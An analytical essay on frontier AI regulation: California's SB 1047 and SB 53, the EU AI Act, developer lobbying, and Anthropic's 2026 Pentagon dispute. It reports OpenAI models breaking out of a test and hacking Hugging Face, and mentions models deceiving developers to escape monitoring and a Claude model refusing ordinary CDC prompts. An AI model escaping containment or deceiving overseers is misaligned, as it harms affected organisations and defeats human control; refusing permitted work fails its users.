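The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Before training a model, the developer would have needed a way to shut it down and a written safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. Independent auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

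Wiener argued that the bill would write into law commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Eight of California's members of Congress had already asked Newsom to veto it.

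California Governor Gavin Newsom warned in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

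Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below SB 1047's computing threshold, which makes Newsom's point about size look prescient. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. backslashN relays a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts.

### What was lost between the two bills

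SB 53 passed its final Senate vote by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The comparison below uses the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No general ban |
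| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but the framework must describe the use of outside assessors |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
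| Updating the computing threshold | A state agency, with a new board's approval | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |

For a model with $1 billion of training compute, the maximum penalty under SB 1047 would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. But SB 1047's large penalties would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while a developer can owe SB 53's penalty before anyone has been hurt. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

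*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. Late amendments also narrowed its protection for whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). SB 1047 would have protected all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

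### From company policy to legal duty

SB 53 gives legal force to several voluntary promises by companies. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The Seoul signatories faced no penalty if they failed to produce one. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments by the day it releases a new frontier model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

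Under these rules, Google would have had more trouble justifying its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google called that release experimental. SB 53's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to others mainly for development or evaluation, but that exception would be hard to apply to a release to the general public. OpenAI said it published no report on GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model. Whether that explanation held would now depend on how much computing power was used to train the model.

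California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but only if the state's attorney general sues. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated the model high-risk for cybersecurity, and its framework seemed to require extra safeguards against such a model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A developer that writes its own rules has an incentive to leave them ambiguous.

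In August, OpenAI reported that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its framework, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI had pledged to halt development at that level until it had better controls, and it released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks later. It may well have had the controls by then. If it hadn't, the attorney general could have sued, which nobody could have done over a purely voluntary pledge.

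A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change doesn't need the state's approval, and the new version may be weaker than the old one. A developer could apparently weaken its framework just before a safeguard became expensive and tell the public four weeks later.

In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Anthropic had written a separate compliance framework for California, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it as long as it published its reasons, which it also did when it changed the voluntary policy. The law prohibits a large developer from having no policy, ignoring its policy, or changing it in secret, but the company mostly decides what the policy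 says.

The case for this approach is that nobody yet knows which precautions work. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, because acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. Two of the report's contributors have since joined companies the law covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, which had earlier named him a trustee, and the adviser Dean Ball is at OpenAI. Their moves are a reason for some caution about the report, though it also argues that California needs stronger testing and better incident reporting.

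### The incident California's law missed

When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, California concluded that the hack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a cyberattack counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

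SB 1047 would probably have covered the hack if the model was large enough. It covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original bill. A law about catastrophes is most useful if it requires companies to report near misses, but SB 53 generally doesn't require a report until somebody has been hurt.

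Newsom has since moved towards SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It also recommends letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, which SB 1047 did not address. Newsom published these proposals two weeks after the midterms, too late to affect the result. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

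### The European rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also put a smaller model in this category because of its capabilities. The developer of any model in the category must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

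Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice, which resembles their own safety policies but commits them to giving the European Commission's AI Office their frameworks and any updates. The main difference from California is that the duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the Act itself, so a developer in Europe can rewrite its framework but must still convince the AI Office that it is managing that risk.

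These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late 2026, and 3% of that is about $1.5 billion, but a fine would be based on its turnover for the previous year, which was much lower.

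The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers, will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were delayed from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In July 2025, more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause that would have covered general-purpose models too.

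The EU delayed rules on familiar harms and kept the ones on catastrophic risk. It may have done so more for convenience than out of concern for the long term, since the rules for general-purpose models were already in force and the strictest ones affect only a few companies. Still, European legislators wrote the rules on catastrophic risk before any AI agent was known to have broken out of a test and attacked a company.

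### The planned investigations

The first major use of the new powers may involve last summer's hacks. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, including whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or slip to January. On 4 December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

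The companies have a plausible legal defence, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in this case. The Commission could answer that developers must also reduce systemic risks from a model's development. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

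If the Commission loses that argument, European law will leave a gap in the months before release, when developers test and use their most capable models internally. California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, but its reporting rule still did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Both legislatures anticipated the general danger, but their definitions may not fit the first real example of it.

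### What the developers asked for

In mid-2026 the heads of three leading developers published proposals within five weeks of each other. Axios reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the start to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of selling a model. Altman suggested an international forum, led by the United States and modelled on the nuclear watchdog, that would certify countries and companies.

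Amodei's proposal would restrict his company soonest. Hassabis's could have little effect on Google for years, and Altman's depends on agreement between governments. But making a proposal commits a company to little, so its position on a bill that is close to becoming law is better evidence of what it will accept.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed it | Sought changes, then gave it cautious support | Opposed it | Opposed it |
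| SB 53 before it passed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | Endorsed it | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it |
| EU code of practice | Signed | Signed | Signed, with reservations | Refused to sign |
| Overriding state laws | In favour, once a federal framework exists | Opposed the 2025 moratorium; states should mostly be free to go further | Lobbied for the moratorium | Lobbied for the moratorium |
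| Spending on the 2026 elections | Its president funded a group opposed to strict state rules | Gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation | Not known to have founded a similar group | Put about $65 million into its own groups for state races |

OpenAI's conduct over SB 53 was more combative than the table suggests. Encode was one of the bill's three sponsors, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). In August 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode as part of the lawsuit with Musk and asked for its communications about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. That could justify questions about Encode's donors, but it is a weaker reason to demand messages about pending legislation.

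### Overriding state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Financial Times reported the next month that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep it. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and senators removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

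State laws on frontier models have not so far caused the problem behind the companies' best argument, which is that fifty different sets of rules would waste effort and might contradict each other. New York and Illinois have passed laws built, like California's, around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on reporting incidents. Newsom presented the law partly as a response to the lack of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

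The ban on state AI rules proposed in 2025 included no federal safety rules to replace them. It would have lasted until 2035, well past the dates by which Altman and Amodei expect AI to transform the world. A developer that took those forecasts seriously and worried about safety had little reason to want ten years without state rules or a federal replacement.

OpenAI has changed its position on state AI laws. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to shield companies from them in exchange for voluntary cooperation. In its June 2026 policy agenda, it supports SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, and wants a federal law to require testing of the most capable models (OpenAI, 2026). It wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks only after a comprehensive federal framework is in place. This is much better for the public than the 2025 proposal, though that depends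 on whether the federal law is stronger than the state laws it replaces.

### Money in the midterms

Leading the Future is the largest group of AI super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million to the political arm of Public First, which opposes Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked both networks' spending for The Intercept. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of its figures, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores.

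Bores wrote New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent heavily against him, and he lost his congressional primary in June 2026. That same month, OpenAI said it supported the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money to Leading the Future, so his donation doesn't prove that OpenAI's statement was insincere. But a legislator considering a similar bill will probably remember the campaign against Bores better than OpenAI's policy agenda.

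Spending by AI super PACs doesn't seem to have persuaded many voters. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and most of the Republicans they backed lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), though possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. Even so, the pressure on politicians to avoid regulating AI came more from donors than from voters.

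### Opposing a bad law for good reasons

A company can care about the long term and still oppose a badly drafted law, which may slow useful safety work, push development to less careful places, or discredit better rules later. SB 1047 was flawed because its computing threshold would have become outdated and "reasonable care" is hard to define for a technology with few settled practices. Meta had a particular reason for concern because it published its models' weights and couldn't control how others used them.

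If a company opposed a bill mainly because of such faults, one would expect it to propose a fix that kept the protection, and to support a later bill that included the fix. OpenAI argued in 2024 that the federal government should handle these risks. For part of 2025, it then asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary measures, which would have weakened public protection. Its 2026 position fits the argument much better.

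SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold, the fault with the best evidence against it, but dropped the shutdown requirement, the yearly audits, the release ban and the large penalties. A campaign mainly against bad drafting should have produced roughly the opposite result. Newsom and the legislators chose some of these changes themselves, but the dropped provisions are ones whose removal would save developers money.

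Anthropic's record is mixed. An early version of SB 1047 would have created a state body to oversee frontier development, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop the new regulator and to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred. After they accepted some of its requests, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

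### Rules that would have cost a developer money

Anthropic's hesitant letter on SB 1047 is still the best example of a developer backing a rule that would have cost it money. The bill needed only the governor's signature to become law, and it would have exposed Anthropic to audits, lawsuits and penalties tied to the cost of computing power, its largest expense. Endorsing SB 53 was a smaller concession, because Anthropic already published most of what that law requires. The companies that signed the EU code also accepted some extra scrutiny, though the AI Act would have bound them anyway.

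The most expensive proposals of 2026 are Amodei's agency that could block releases and the compulsory federal testing that OpenAI supports. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because smaller rivals, unlike Anthropic, could not afford to comply. Kahn reports that Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and spare smaller ones. SB 53 supports his reply to some extent, since its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A power to block releases would also first affect the company with the strongest model, which was arguably Anthropic in late 2026.

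Newsom's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would be a harder test. Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned about this danger, and both use AI to speed up their research. A state cap could slow that research while leaving developers in other countries free to continue, so a company could oppose it out of concern for safety or to protect its lead. A company that opposed it for safety reasons could show this by offering to support the same cap in a federal law, with a date and a penalty.

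## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over who sets the limits

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor, and two courts have since disagreed about whether officials broke the law. Most of the promises examined so far involved a conflict between a developer's mission and its commercial interests. This case also raises the question of who is entitled to set such limits, because the developer's judgement conflicted with an elected government's.

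### The ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

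In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He added that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that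 Claude was essential to it.

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The designation was much narrower than his announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

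Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had written the four-page memo that justified the designation. In it he called Anthropic a "hostile party". Two days later he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the designations separately, because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear cases under one of the two laws. Judge Rita Lin in California sided with Anthropic in a first ruling on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

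On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She found that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. It argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin thought this distrust was hard to reconcile with the government's continuing talks about using Anthropic's Mythos model.

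On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology industry association, explains the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers people who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile actors. The majority replied that to manipulate something can mean to control it skilfully, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any supplier willing to enforce a limit the Pentagon found unreasonable.

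The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas concluded the Pentagon acted because contract talks had failed. He reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept giving it work throughout 2024 and 2025 and acted only after the talks failed.

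Katsas's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the federal housing finance agency had to stop too, or why a military supplier couldn't use Claude for unrelated work. Lin's finding of retaliation fits those wider bans better. The rulings conflict less in practice than in their reasoning, because the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and Lin had already blocked the wider bans.

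Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The administration is not fully united. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist in September after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

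### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the contract let the military use OpenAI's models for "any lawful purpose". The contract also noted that current laws or policies did not allow fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI has separately published principles for its national security work, which include its own limits.

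| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's contract | OpenAI's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where it is legal | Any lawful purpose | No "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic monitoring |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's technology | Any lawful purpose | No use of force without "appropriate human judgment" |
| Who could loosen the limits | Anthropic | Probably Congress or the Pentagon, by changing law or policy | OpenAI |

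Suppose a commander wants to send drones to attack any tank they find in a certain valley during the next six hours. OpenAI could support this mission after close review, because its principles don't require a person to approve each strike as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. Anthropic would probably refuse, because the drones would choose and attack individual tanks by themselves. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012, so OpenAI's limit may add little to existing policy.

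OpenAI's principles on surveillance are in some ways more specific than Anthropic's two-word prohibition. They rule out using AI to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights, or to infer sensitive traits and use them against people. But their use of the word "unauthorized" could still allow a programme that officials have properly approved.

OpenAI writes that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. Yet it also reserves the right to refuse some uses. So OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less about whether a supplier may set limits than about where to set them and how far to insist on them in a contract.

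### The government's case

Americans elect a president to command the armed forces and a Congress to fund and regulate them. If a supplier can rule out uses that the law allows, unelected people are setting part of the country's defence policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A military that depends on many suppliers also can't easily plan around different ethical rules for each one.

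Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, a company executive could have been deciding during an attack whether the military could use software it already had. Amodei denies ever seeking a role in operational decisions, but a company that grants exceptions case by case would have one, even if it only meant to be flexible.

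The government also worried about reliability. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. A model can refuse a request without its developer intervening, and in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. The military uses a different version, which it can test before deployment. Katsas's worry is a good reason for testing, but it applies to every developer's models.

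Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to DW. If so, Anthropic's limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. The Pentagon objected mainly to the precedent, which a government can reasonably do even when the first case is harmless.

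### Anthropic's case

Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's AI is not reliable enough for them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving it.

A targeting system can seem accurate and still be dangerous. Suppose it classifies vehicles correctly 99% of the time and scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It will correctly identify 99 of the military vehicles, but it will also mistake 99 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles for military ones. Half the vehicles it selects for attack will be civilian. A developer that has studied how its model fails may recognise such a problem before a customer does.

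Amodei argues that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. When Congress wrote the current rules, the labour of reading millions of files also limited what officials could do. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of the life of everyone in the country at once. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal doesn't fully answer this, because Amodei was worried about practices that are legal.

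Anthropic also kept this promise when doing so was expensive. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. The refusal also helped Anthropic commercially in some ways, since many consumers switched from ChatGPT to Claude, but the company could hardly have counted on those gains outweighing a federal ban.

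In the same month, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development, probably because of pressure to keep up with competitors. Refusing two military uses put it under less of that pressure than a pause would have, because it lost customers but could still build better models.

### Deciding well and being entitled to decide

If Anthropic was right that Claude isn't reliable enough to control weapons, the Pentagon should listen, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should have the final word. A patient may refuse an operation even when the surgeon knows better whether it is wise. An elected government can likewise be entitled to make a decision and still make it badly.

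The political scientist Robert Dahl examined the gap between competence and authority in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) by considering what he called guardianship, Plato's old idea that a minority with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. An AI company would be asking for a modern form of guardianship if it claimed the right to decide for humanity because it has greater foresight. Anthropic has not claimed this, but Dahl's objections help show how much authority its expertise can support.

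Dahl doubted that the guardians could ever know enough, because public decisions involve moral choices as well as technical ones. In the vehicle example, engineers can measure the 99%, but they may know very little about war. Whether a military should ever accept such a risk to civilians, perhaps to stop an invasion, is a moral question, and nobody has shown that engineers answer it better than other people.

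He was equally sceptical about virtue, since guardians can start with good intentions and still come to confuse their own interests with everybody's. An article in Small Wars Journal similarly calls Anthropic's virtue "selective" because the company warns that AI will eliminate many jobs while selling AI as fast as it can. This doesn't show that Anthropic's two limits were wrong, but it is a reason not to base anyone's authority on the company's character.

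Dahl's most practical objection to rule by guardians is that people have no peaceful way to replace guardians who decide badly, whereas voters can remove a government. Neither voters nor ordinary stockholders can remove Anthropic's founders as a group. Dahl did not object to relying on experts as long as the public could take back the power it had lent them. An independent central bank passes that test because a legislature can change its powers.

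### Replies to Dahl

Elected governments can also escape control. Dahl himself argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had in effect handed nuclear strategy to a small group of guardians within their elected government. In 2026 Trump and Hegseth used social media to announce their bans before Michael had finished his memo, and the government's restrictions on new models in June followed no published criteria. Surveillance makes this problem worse because officials who can track their critics may become harder to vote out. The argument from elections is therefore weakest when a government wants tools that could help it stay in power.

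Another reply is that people not yet born have no vote, although decisions about AI could affect them more than anyone. This is a gap in democratic authority, but a company doesn't fill it by saying it cares about the future. Future people didn't choose Anthropic's founders or OpenAI's directors either, and can never dismiss them. The gap is a better argument for public bodies with a duty to consider the long term, because present voters can at least monitor those bodies.

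Anthropic's strongest defense is that refusing to sell something is different from governing. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI signed within days of that meeting. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier and offered to keep providing Claude during the transition. Anthropic's refusal meant only that the military would have to use another company's model, whereas a veto would have prevented the military from acting.

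The distinction would weaken if Anthropic had the only model good enough for the job, or if every frontier developer agreed to refuse together, because a few private companies could then decide what the military was able to do. Anthropic also wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon while limiting how the military used its product. Software licences often contain such limits, but they give the seller some continuing influence that a simple refusal does not.

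The government took its refusal to do business further than Anthropic did. It was free to stop buying Claude, as Lin emphasised, but it also tried to stop other organisations from buying it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyers made the same point to the appeals court. Elected officials' authority over the military's purchases doesn't give them a right to punish a supplier for declining a contract.

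### Whom the public trusts

Surveys have found little confidence in either side. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. About 62% had little or no confidence in the government, and 59% had little or none in the companies. Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, and 53% had little or no confidence in the government, compared with 55% for the companies. These small gaps don't show which is trusted more, because the two questions were about different jobs. Someone could think that officials mean well but don't understand AI, and also expect companies, which do understand it, to put profit first.

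Survey results depend heavily on wording and timing. In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the United States 44% did and 47% did not, a much more even split than in the earlier survey. Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, so findings about Americans may not hold elsewhere.

In a May 2025 survey of about 3,000 American adults by Gallup and Bentley University, only 31% said they trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, though "businesses" includes every company that uses AI, not just developers. In another Gallup survey that spring, for a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Many Americans seem to doubt that the government can regulate AI well but still want it to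 try.

These surveys all predate the dispute, and none of their questions covered who should set limits on military use. The results suggest that a company can't justify overriding officials by pointing to public distrust of government, because the public distrusts companies about as much.

### Why both sides need courts and legislatures

Anthropic needed a court to stop the government from driving away customers who had nothing to do with the Pentagon. The government benefits from the courts too, because officials who claim to act under the law need someone independent to confirm it. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, warns against flimsy allegations that a business threatens national security. If courts accepted every such allegation, companies would have little reason to tell the government about weaknesses in their models. Law360's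 *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warns in its request for a rehearing that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

But the judges were deciding only what existing law allows. Congress can decide whether AI should choose targets or search through Americans' data. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" is only as safe as the laws themselves, and Anthropic's limits don't apply to customers who buy from OpenAI. A statute requiring human approval for each strike, or restricting the use of purchased data, would apply whichever company supplied the model. Anthropic would then have less reason to insist on its own limits, and the Pentagon could no longer object that an unelected company had written the limits.

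In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal information that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. The Senate never passed the bill, so the purchases Amodei described were still legal when he refused Hegseth's terms.
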